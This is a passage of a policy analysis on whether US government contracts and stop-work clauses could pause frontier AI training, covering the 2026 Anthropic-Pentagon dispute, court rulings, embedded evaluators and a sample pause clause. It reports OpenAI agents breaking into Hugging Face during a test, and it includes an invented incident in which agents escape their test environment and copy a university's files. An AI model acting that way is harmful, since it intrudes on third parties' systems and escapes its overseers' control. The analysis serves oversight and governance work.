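In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department that has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after their release, so it could test them and suggest improvements.

These agreements are voluntary, and the government buys nothing under them, so it has no paid work to stop and no contract price to adjust. The institute could warn a company about a model and ask it to wait. OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 shows that a company may agree, but it can also refuse.

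A testing agreement could still lead to a paid pause if the testers found a problem that justified one and another agency had the power to order it under a separate contract with the developer. The two agreements would need to refer to each other, or the contracting officer might never see the test results.

The classified-use agreements of 2026 are harder to assess because the companies and the Pentagon don't seem to have published the full agreements or their dollar values. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI announced that the Pentagon would use its models on classified networks. The extracts it released cover how the military may use the models, including limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. News reports in February described a similar arrangement for xAI's Grok.

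The published extracts place limits on the customer, not on the supplier as a pause right would. It makes sense that the negotiations concentrated on permitted uses, because a military customer that has just fought for wider access to a model is unlikely to ask for the right to stop its development. The Pentagon may still have obtained that right through its standard terms.

### Which records would settle the question

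Reading the signed agreements would settle most of these uncertainties. The Department of Defense requires its officers to upload each other-transaction agreement to an internal system, Electronic Document Access, so someone inside the department with the right permissions could check the four 2025 awards for a stop-work article.

The department reports prototype agreements to the Federal Procurement Data System, which records dates, amounts and modifications but doesn't normally include the full terms. Outsiders could still confirm the form of the Google and xAI awards from their award numbers, because a 9 in the ninth position marks a prototype or production other transaction agreement.

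A congressional committee could learn more by asking the Government Accountability Office to report how many of the Pentagon's AI agreements contain a right to stop work. Prototype agreements that provide for more than $5 million in payments must give the Comptroller General, who heads the office, access to records, so agreements with a $200 million ceiling should be covered. The office could report the number without publishing anything sensitive about the models.

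Anyone can also file a request under the Freedom of Information Act. The department can withhold a company's proposal, confidential business plan and certain technical information for five years after receiving them. That protection doesn't cover the signed agreement, although the department could still remove trade secrets or classified passages from it.

A narrow request would have the best chance. It could ask for the agreement's articles on duration, termination, changes, funding and disputes, and any later amendment that lets the government suspend work. These articles contain little about how a model works, so the department would have fewer grounds to withhold them than to withhold the technical annexes.

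For GSA purchases, the requester would need both the schedule contract and the agency's order, because an agency can add terms when it orders. For sales through Palantir or another intermediary, the requester would need the subcontract as well as the government's contract, but the subcontract is private and the government may not have a copy. The developers could clear up much of this by publishing the relevant articles of their agreements, as OpenAI did with its terms on permitted uses.

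The table is current as of November 2026. "Likely" and "likely absent" are inferences from each agreement's legal form, and none of the agreements is confirmed to let the government stop work.

| Agreement | Date | Form and value | Right to stop work | Right to end the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and the Defense Department | June 2025 | Prototype other transaction agreement, up to $200 million | Unknown | Likely |
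| Anthropic and the Defense Department | July 2025 | Prototype other transaction agreement, up to $200 million | Unknown | Likely |
| Google and xAI with the Defense Department | July 2025 | Probably prototype other transaction agreements, up to $200 million each | Unknown | Likely |
| GSA's low-price deals | August and September 2025 | Commercial purchases, $1 or less per agency | Unknown | Likely |
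| Sales through Palantir, Ask Sage and cloud firms | Various | Resale or subcontract, values mostly unpublished | Unknown | Likely, but only against the main contractor |
| OpenAI and Anthropic with the Commerce Department | August 2024 | Voluntary testing agreements, no purchase | Likely absent | Unknown |
| Classified-use agreements with OpenAI and xAI | February 2026 | Form and value unpublished | Unknown | Unknown |
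| GSA's draft AI clause | March 2026, later revised | Proposed term for AI purchases | Not among its reported subjects | Depends on the rest of the contract |

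## What a stop-work order would halt at an AI developer, and what it would not

The stop-work clause in the FAR lets an agency halt only "the work called for by this contract", so the effect of an order on an AI developer depends on what the agency bought. The agency might have bought access to a finished model, a prototype that the developer would build on a finished model, or the training of a new model. An order could halt a large training run only if the agency was paying for the training.

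### Subscriptions to an existing model

Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs subscribes to a chatbot for 5,000 employees under a contract that contains the stop-work clause. The contract requires the developer to give those employees access and keep the service running. The developer finished training the model before the department signed. If the contracting officer ordered a full stop, the employees would lose their chatbot, but the developer's researchers would keep training the next model.

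Several agencies were using AI in roughly this way in early 2026. Staff at the Department of Health and Human Services could ask Anthropic's Claude questions, and the Office of Personnel Management had listed it as a pilot, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

In March 2026, after President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products (for reasons described below), the National Nuclear Security Administration sent the company "stop-work" orders. The agency, part of the Energy Department, also told its own teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended its employees' access to Claude. Judge Rita Lin describes these steps in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Nothing suggests that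 they slowed Anthropic's research, and about five weeks later the company announced a new model, Mythos.

In some cases, a stop-work order to the developer would leave the model running. For defence systems, Anthropic hands a finished model to the department or its main contractor and can't access, change or shut down that copy afterwards. The order would halt deliveries and technical support, but officials would have to turn off the copy themselves.

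Upgrades are a harder case, but an order could probably keep a new model from the department's employees without stopping the company from making it. If a subscription promises the developer's newest model, the department could argue that the contract also calls for training the next one. This argument has some support, because Anthropic can't patch Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace the old one. But a promise to supply whatever the company releases doesn't oblige it to train anything. The company would train the next model for its other customers anyway, and hardly any of the cost would belong to the department's contract.

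### Prototypes built on a model

If Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Defense Department includes a right to stop work, an order could halt the fine-tuning of prototypes on the department's data, the engineering that fits the model into military systems, and the joint work with defence experts.

But fine-tuning adjusts a finished model and normally takes far less computation than building one. Anthropic could keep training the general model that later prototypes would start from.

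An order might also miss the source of the danger. Suppose tests showed that the department's prototype could break into secure networks. The prototype would probably have inherited most of that ability from Anthropic's general model. The order would stop work only on the prototype, and Anthropic would still be selling the general model to its other customers.

Anthropic also sells Claude Gov, a set of models custom-built for national security customers. A stop-work order could halt the training of the next version if a government contract called for Anthropic to build it, because the training would be work under that contract. If Anthropic built it with its own money and then sold access, the order could not halt the training, because the government would only be buying access, as a chatbot subscriber does.

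### Contracts that pay for training

If the Defense Department paid a developer $300 million to train a model from scratch to the department's specification, the training would be work called for by the contract. Because the clause allows a partial stop, the contracting officer could halt the run while letting the developer continue to test the partly trained model and guard it against theft. This is the only situation in which the ordinary clause would do what supporters of a paid pause want, and it would stop only that one run.

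The closest published examples are Anthropic's fine-tuned prototypes and its custom-built government models, and neither seems to go this far.

Even under a training contract, a stop-work order could leave much of the developer's work unaffected. The developer would want to sell the resulting model to other customers, so it might insist on building the general model at its own expense and limiting the contract to adapting it for the department. An order would then halt only the adaptation.

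If the government paid a quarter of the cost of a training run that the developer wanted to do anyway, the two could disagree about whether a stop-work order covered the whole run. The department could argue that the contract called for all of it, since the developer can't deliver a quarter of a model. The developer could reply that the department had bought a copy of the result and that the run belonged to the company. It might offer to refund the government's share and keep going. The stop-work clause doesn't settle this, so the contract would have to specify how much of the run an order covers.

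The developer could also move its chips to another training run during the halt.

| What the agency buys | What an order would halt | What the developer could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a finished model | The agency's access, support and upgrades | All its training |
| A prototype built on a model | Fine-tuning and engineering for the agency | Training of the general model |
| Training of a model for the government | That training run | Its other training runs |

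### How much a contract is worth to a developer

A stop-work order that can't halt a training run might still pressure the developer to pause it. An agency could stop the work it pays for and tell the developer it would be more willing to resume that work if the developer also paused its other training. Whether the developer gave in would depend on how much it needed the contract.

Anthropic's defence agreement has a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. In May 2026 the company put its revenue run rate (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at $47 billion. The agreement's yearly maximum is about 0.2 percent of that. A 90-day stop would delay at most about $25 million in payments. The actual amounts are probably lower, because the department doesn't have to spend up to the ceiling.

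If Google's and xAI's awards of the same size also run for two years, the share of revenue at stake depends only on the size of the company:

| Developer's annual revenue | Share that $100 million a year represents |
|---:|---:|
| $500 million | 20% |
| $1 billion | 10% |
| $10 billion | 1% |
| $47 billion | 0.2% |

OpenAI and Google both earn well over $10 billion a year, so the figure is below 1 percent for them. A young company with $500 million in revenue would find a halt much harder to absorb, but a company that size is also less likely to be training the most capable models.

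A stop-work order is an especially weak threat because the government compensates the contractor for the halt. Threatening to terminate the contract would put more pressure on a developer. But few executives would risk their company's place at the frontier by halting all training to save 0.2 percent of sales.

A government customer provides more than revenue, though. The Defense Department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret projects, and the company presumably would not want to repeat the process. Private customers may take the government's trust as a sign of quality, and firms that sell to the government may drop a supplier the government has turned against. A dispute in 2026 tested how much these effects matter.

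### The dispute over permitted uses

The Defense Department had been using Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't see how the department used the model. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform, and officials asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered that any contract for AI services include such a term. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

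Anthropic's case was partly technical. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the department that Claude couldn't yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes things possible that existing law wasn't written to deal with. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

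In making the department's case, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, feared that the company might disable or alter a model in the middle of an operation. The government also pointed out that in 2025 a commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and that an Anthropic executive had later questioned the model's use in a military operation. Lin notes that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the refusals and told the department that it had no objection to the operation.

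One can accept the government's argument without believing that Anthropic would sabotage anything. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier that can withhold critical technology, or attach conditions to it, creates a risk whatever the supplier intends. A military commander could reasonably worry about that risk.

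On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26.

The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Defense Department up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Defense Department within hours (New Hampshire Public Radio, *OpenAI announces Pentagon deal after Trump bans Anthropic*, 2026).

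Under an ordinary termination, Anthropic could still have sold to everyone else. The court explained in its March preliminary injunction ruling that Hegseth's ban went much further, because a company that used Claude for a customer-service chatbot could no longer be a defence contractor. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, pointed out that the department could have wound down its dealings with Anthropic through ordinary procurement channels. Instead, on March 3, the department formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

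It isn't clear how many contracts the government ended. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, states that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic. But the government argued in the California case that it hadn't yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts. By then, a preliminary injunction in that case had restored the previous status quo.

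### The Defense Production Act as a compulsory alternative

The Defense Production Act is a 1950 law that, among other things, lets the President require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and put them ahead of other work. Unlike a contract clause, such an order doesn't need the company's consent, so Hegseth's threat to use the act was potentially more powerful than anything in Anthropic's agreement. He didn't carry out the threat, so no court had to decide whether the act can force a developer to remove its limits on use.

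The threat would be awkward to adapt to a pause, because Hegseth wanted the company to supply more and a pause would require it to do less. The government might try to order so much computing work that the developer had little capacity left for training, but the developer could argue that the government didn't need the work. The company would presumably be paid for the computing it supplied, but not for the training it put off.

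The act can also support measures much milder than an order to halt a training run. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on it to require developers to report on their largest training runs, though President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

Hegseth's threat later hurt the government in court. Lin reasoned that using the act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, which didn't fit the government's claim days later that the company endangered national security. Officials who wanted to pause a developer on safety grounds would weaken their case in the same way if they also threatened to requisition its models.

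### How the courts ruled

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, 2026, because the department had used two statutes that are challenged in different courts. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), covers similar risks from "any person".

In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond before imposing the ban. She also held that Anthropic didn't fit the definition of a supply-chain risk in § 3252, and that the statute didn't allow Hegseth to stop defence contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

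Lin distinguished between the government's power as a customer and its power as a sovereign. A customer can refuse or end a contract, but a permanent government-wide ban, together with a boycott by other companies, went well beyond that. She also thought officials had tried to make an example of Anthropic to deter others, which is closer to regulation. Her ruling still leaves the department free to choose another AI supplier and to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

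Some of the agencies won on one claim because they had taken only interim steps. They included the Department of Veterans Affairs, which had suspended access to Claude "until further guidance". That may matter for a 90-day stop-work order, since an agency could say that it too was only waiting to decide. But such an order could still be challenged, because Lin found that even those agencies had taken part in unlawful retaliation.

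The appeals court in Washington, D.C., took a different view of the other statute. On April 8 it declined to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case, describing the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

The majority held that FASCSA doesn't require malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The department's reasonable fear that the model might refuse to work during an operation was enough. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the statute did require it. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, concluding that Anthropic was designated because it refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C.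 Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

Both rulings can stand because they apply different statutes, although the judges disagreed about why the government acted. The § 3252 designation and the wider bans remain blocked, but the Defense Department can still exclude Anthropic under FASCSA.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

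### How much pressure Anthropic felt

The contract's value doesn't seem to have swayed Anthropic much. The company risked a $200 million agreement over two restrictions and offered to help its customer leave. Bargaining had some effect, since Anthropic had already given up most of its other limits, but it failed on the points the company considered essential. A frontier developer might well consider its freedom to train new models essential too.

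The wider measures were much more dangerous to the company. Anthropic estimated that the full set would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and its revenue from customers connected with the Defense Department by half or more. If "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, the loss would be at least 20 times the yearly value of the defence agreement and about 4 percent of the May run rate. Anthropic was trying to win a lawsuit when it made this estimate, but the government didn't rebut it.

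Some other customers followed the government in moving away from Anthropic. Lockheed Martin announced that it would look to other suppliers, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). It expected little disruption because it didn't depend on any single supplier. Another business partner replaced Claude with a rival's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with questions, and some investors were worried.

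Most of this pressure came from the public accusations and the ban on dealing with defence contractors. A stop-work order on one contract is not an accusation against the contractor, and an agency can issue one merely because its plans have changed. If officials publicly linked an order to a safety problem, customers would probably worry more, but the order still wouldn't require them to leave.

The government's lawyers also told Lin that the § 3252 designation was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Defence contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to the law firm Wiley's account of the hearings, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. A customer that can keep the product for the rest of its business has less reason to abandon the supplier.

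Anthropic's later success suggests that it could withstand losing the Defense Department's business. On November 19, 2026, while the FASCSA designation was in force, it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing ever, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The company says the exclusion cost it billions in business. That may be true, since a company growing that quickly can lose billions in sales and still attract investors. The listing doesn't show how Anthropic would have done under the full ban, which Lin had blocked since March.

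The government depended on Anthropic too. Hegseth gave the department up to six months to replace Claude and expected the company to keep supplying it in the meantime. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use the model. An agency that depends on a developer would hesitate to stop work under its own contract, because its staff would be the first to lose out.

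### Using the same pressure to halt training

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department is the closest test so far of whether the government can use its contracts to change how a frontier developer behaves. The department wanted permission to use a finished model in more ways. Nobody asked Anthropic to stop training, and the company could have accepted the department's terms without delaying its next model. A demand to halt training would hurt a developer more and would have less to do with the product the department was buying.

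That weaker connection would matter in court. If a department declined to renew a contract because the developer wouldn't accept a pause clause, it would be acting much like any customer that can't agree terms. If the department told defence contractors to boycott the developer until training stopped, Lin's reasoning suggests it would need a statute that clearly allowed this. A developer that had campaigned publicly against a pause could also claim retaliation, and angry social media posts by officials would help prove it.

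FASCSA may give the government more leeway. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court thought it significant that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send the department updates. An agency could try to apply this reasoning to a developer that kept training after an alarming test result, arguing that its next update might be unsafe. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling could turn FASCSA into a tool against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs. But the government couldn't be sure of winning a dispute about the pace of training, because that differs from a dispute about restrictions on use.

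Even if the government won, it would only have excluded a product. The developer would lose its defence sales but could continue its training runs with money from other sources.

Such threats could also make a voluntary pause clause harder to negotiate. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. A company that expects a disagreement over contract terms to end in a boycott might decide not to sell to the government at all, and without a contract it can't receive a stop-work order.

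Competition makes pressure on a single developer even less useful for getting a pause. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI's announcement within hours of the ban supported his claim. Having alternatives helps a department find a more cooperative supplier, but if it dropped a developer for refusing to pause and gave the work to a rival, it would be paying a company that was still training models.

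## Writing a contract clause that could pause training

The standard stop-work clause covers only work the government is buying, so an agency that wanted to pause a developer's private training would have to negotiate a new clause. The parties would need to agree on what the clause covers, what triggers an order, who signs it, how long it lasts, how to check that training has stopped, what the government pays, and what happens if the developer keeps training.

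### Which work the clause covers

The obvious way to separate frontier training from ordinary software work is by the amount of computation. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and a pause clause could use the same threshold. A developer running 100,000 chips, each completing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach it in about 29 days. An outsider could estimate the amount of computation from the number of chips and the hours they run, without seeing the model.

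A developer could get around a badly written threshold by stopping just below it, saving the model and calling the next stage a new run. The clause should therefore count all the computation that went into a model, including the computation used for any earlier model it builds on. It should also cover runs that the developer plans to take past the threshold. Otherwise, the government could issue a stop-work order only after most of the work was done.

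The clause should name reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Developers often do this after a model's main training, so a clause about "training a new model" might not cover it. Much of the computation goes into the model's attempts, which look like ordinary use of the model, so the clause should include that computation in the training total.

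The hardest choice is whether the clause should cover a company's internal use of its own models. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Internal use also speeds up work on the next model, so if an order stopped training but left thousands of AI agents designing experiments, the developer might lose much less than 90 days of progress.

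But a ban on all internal use would stop the company from using its models to fix the fault that caused the halt. A reasonable compromise would ban any use of AI to make a frontier model more capable, but exempt security, safety testing and service to existing customers. It could also allow the developer a small amount of training for safety research. Running 10²⁴ operations a month would occupy the 100,000 chips for about seven hours.

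### What triggers an order, and who signs it

Under the standard clause, an officer can stop work "at any time". Few developers would accept that for their whole research programme, especially after Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for public criticism. A clause that allowed a stop only after specific events would be easier to accept. Those events might include a model breaking into an outside computer system, a test result above an agreed level of capability, or the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

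A short list of dangers can miss the one that arises, while a general phrase such as "serious safety concern" gives officials almost as much freedom as no list. Developers would probably insist on the list. The agency could ask for a yearly review so the parties can add new dangers.

OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon forbids the "intentional" use of its system for domestic surveillance. Tillipman points out that compliance may then depend on how someone describes a use, whatever its effect. The word would cause even more trouble in a pause clause, because the parties could argue for weeks about whether a model can intend anything. A better clause would test whether the model entered a system without the owner's permission.

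The contracting officer has to sign the stop-work order because it commits the government to pay. But a procurement official is poorly equipped to judge a model, and *Governance as a "Blocker"* warns that retirements, buyouts and layoffs are depleting the government's purchasing staff. The clause could require a written finding from a technical body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, along with the approval of the agency's head. These steps would take a day or two. If that seemed too slow, the clause could let the officer alone order a 72-hour halt while the others reviewed the evidence.

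### How long the halt lasts

A halt could last for a set period or until the developer fixes the problem. Tying the halt to a fix suits the purpose better, but an agency that was never satisfied could prolong it indefinitely. The developer would want a firm time limit, and so would the agency if it was paying by the day.

One workable arrangement is an initial pause of 30 days, with one extension to 90 days if the technical body makes a new finding. The order would then lapse unless both sides agreed to continue. The standard clause requires the contractor to resume work when the order lapses, but a pause clause should allow the developer to resume without requiring it.

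The parties could also agree on a staged restart. The developer would train to the next checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, and continue only if that copy passed the test the earlier one had failed.

### Checking compliance, including at cloud providers

An agency can check a halt by looking at how the developer's chips were used. The developer's job records show what each chip was doing, and electricity use gives a rough check on those records. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider knows how many the developer rented and for how long, but doesn't always know what ran on them.

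The cloud provider hasn't signed the government's contract, so it has no duty to report anything. The developer would have to put that duty into its own agreement with the provider before any halt. The pause clause should also cover companies the developer controls and work it pays others to do. Otherwise, the developer could move the training run to a subsidiary abroad.

The government already has inspectors for ordinary contracts. The *FAR Overhaul* text lists engineering surveillance and checks on contractual safety requirements among the tasks contracting officers normally delegate to contract administration offices. An office can decline a delegated task if it lacks the resources, and few of its inspectors are likely to be able to read training logs. Outside evaluators who already work inside AI developers are a more promising source of help.

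#### The evaluators pledged in September 2026

Anthropic's chief executive proposed in September 2026 that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would verify that each developer keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls this the key step for verifying any promise about the pace of development. Anthropic committed to it unilaterally, and Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would match it.

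On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun work. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. The evaluators probably have enough access to tell whether a large training run has stopped, since they wouldn't need to know the model's architecture for that.

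OpenAI's arrangements, signed on November 16, would be much less useful for this purpose. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a newsletter article, describes four separate projects:

- Apollo Research has six people for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against OpenAI.
- METR is examining misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour.
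- Goodfire is studying the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the four assessors checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The assessors also can't read the company's internal messages, and they must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees who aren't pre-approved. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. But a developer could fairly easily hide a training run during a halt if the only evaluator on site had come to study something else.

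A contract could close much of this gap. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims, and "we have halted this training" is such a claim. The contract could require the developer to keep an evaluator in place throughout its term, let the evaluator report directly to the contracting officer, and treat any loss of access during a halt as a breach.

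A pause clause would need to address who picks the evaluator, because the companies currently pick their own. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, objects that a funder of the evaluator METR has personal ties to Anthropic's leadership, though METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The article also puts Anthropic's payments to another evaluator, Accenture, at $1 billion over five years. The agency could approve the evaluator and pay it directly.

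Neither pledge is consent to a halt. Amodei wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training", only taking enough time to make models safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. He supports speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, so Anthropic might accept a clause covering work on such systems more readily than one covering all training.

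#### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The agreement is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, and fills a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Each company promised four layers of control:

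- internal controls on its models during training and deployment
- an internal team to make sure those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to oversee all of this and see that the company fixes any problems

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't create a government auditor or choose a testing method. None of the four layers gives anyone outside a company the power to stop its work. The accord has still had some effect, since OpenAI presented its November assessments as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

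An agency could make the four promises binding by copying them into its next contract with each company. A company would find it awkward to refuse terms it had already promised publicly. The agency could also require the external auditor to confirm that a halt was real and the board committee to certify it. It would still have to negotiate separately for the right to order a halt.

The accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). But for now, the administration prefers what Trump called "self-policing". A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027. That report may show whether the preference is changing.

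### Payment and breach

The parties could price a halt by adding up the developer's costs afterwards or by agreeing on a daily rate in advance. A daily rate avoids most of the disputes over standby and replacement work that arise under the standard clause.

They would also have to decide whether the developer gets paid when its own carelessness caused the halt. Paying would reward poor safety work, but refusing to pay would give the developer a reason to hide incidents. The clause could set the full rate when the developer reports an incident within a day and half the rate when someone else discovers it.

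If the developer ignores an order, ordinary contract remedies are weak. The government would struggle to prove how much money it lost because the developer kept training. The parties could agree on damages in advance, but courts don't enforce an amount that works as a penalty instead of a reasonable estimate of the loss. Courts are also reluctant to order a party to perform a contract.

The agency could withhold payment for the halt and terminate the contract for default, which would damage the developer's record with other agencies. It would have a stronger remedy if the developer collected a daily rate for idle chips while still training on them. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly bills the government for something it didn't do can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties.

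The clause might not stop a company that thought another three months of training was worth billions. It would work best on a developer that broadly accepted the need for it.

### A sample clause

The following text is an illustration, not a tested legal form. Annex A would list capability limits and Annex B the daily rate.

> **1. Covered work.** Covered work means (a) training, including reinforcement learning, of any model whose total training computation exceeds 10²⁶ operations or will do so under the Developer's plans, and (b) any use of AI to make such a model more capable. It includes work by companies the Developer controls and work it pays others to do.
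>
> **2. Exceptions.** The Developer may continue safety testing, security work and service to existing customers. It may use up to 10²⁴ operations in any 30 days to train models for safety research.
>
> **3. Triggers.** The Government may order a halt if a Developer's model enters an outside computer system without the owner's permission, if a model exceeds a limit in Annex A, or if someone steals the weights of a covered model.
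>
> **4. Order.** The Contracting Officer must sign the order and attach (a) the agency head's approval and (b) a written finding by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that a trigger occurred and that further covered work could increase the danger.
>
> **5. Duration.** The Developer must stop covered work within 24 hours of receiving the order. The order expires 30 days after receipt. With a new finding, the Government may extend it once, to no more than 90 days in total. When the order ends, the Developer may resume.
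>
> **6. Checking.** An evaluator acceptable to both parties may inspect all records of the Developer's computing and report to the Contracting Officer. The Developer must ensure that its cloud providers give the evaluator their usage records.
>
> **7. Payment.** The Government must pay the rate in Annex B for each day of the halt, or half that rate if the Developer did not report the trigger within 24 hours of discovering it.
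>
> **8. Breach.** If the Developer continues covered work during a halt, it forfeits payment under paragraph 7 and the Government may terminate this agreement for default.

### The clause in an invented incident

Suppose a developer called Larkfield signs this clause in a prototype agreement with the Defense Department. It is training a model on the 100,000 chips described above, which it rents from a cloud provider. On Monday, March 1, 2027, agents running on the half-trained model leave their test environment and copy files from a university's server. Larkfield notices that evening and qualifies for the full daily rate by telling the department the next morning.

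Larkfield argues that the server had no password, so nobody broke in. The university confirms that it gave no permission, which is all the clause requires. The Center finds that more training could make the agents better at escaping, the Secretary approves, and Larkfield receives the order on March 3. By the next day it has saved a checkpoint and stopped the run.

A week later, the evaluator finds two problems. First, several hundred agents running on an older Larkfield model are still writing code for the new model's training. Larkfield had assumed this was ordinary office work, but the clause covers any use of AI to make a frontier model more capable, so Larkfield has to stop the agents.

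The cloud provider's records also show the chips doing 4 percent of their usual work. Over 30 days that would come to about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the research allowance. The evaluator checks the job records and finds that four-fifths of the work is customer traffic. The rest is safety research, which fits within the allowance.

The order would expire on April 2. The Center hasn't finished its tests, so it makes a new finding and the department extends the halt, which can now last until June 1. Larkfield fixes the fault, the model passes on May 10, and the officer lifts the order 68 days after it arrived.

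The clause worked here, but it had two large gaps. It gave the department no power to withdraw the older model from customers, even if that model had the same fault. And Larkfield's rivals, who hadn't signed anything, trained for all 68 days.

### Whether an agency may set terms for private work

The President's main power over federal purchasing comes from the Procurement Act of 1949, which lets him issue policies he considers necessary for an economical and efficient purchasing system. Presidents have sometimes used it to influence how contractors run the rest of their business. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., allowed President Carter to deny large contracts to companies that ignored his wage and price guidelines. The court thought the policy was closely enough connected to economy and efficiency because lower wages and prices could reduce what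 the government paid.

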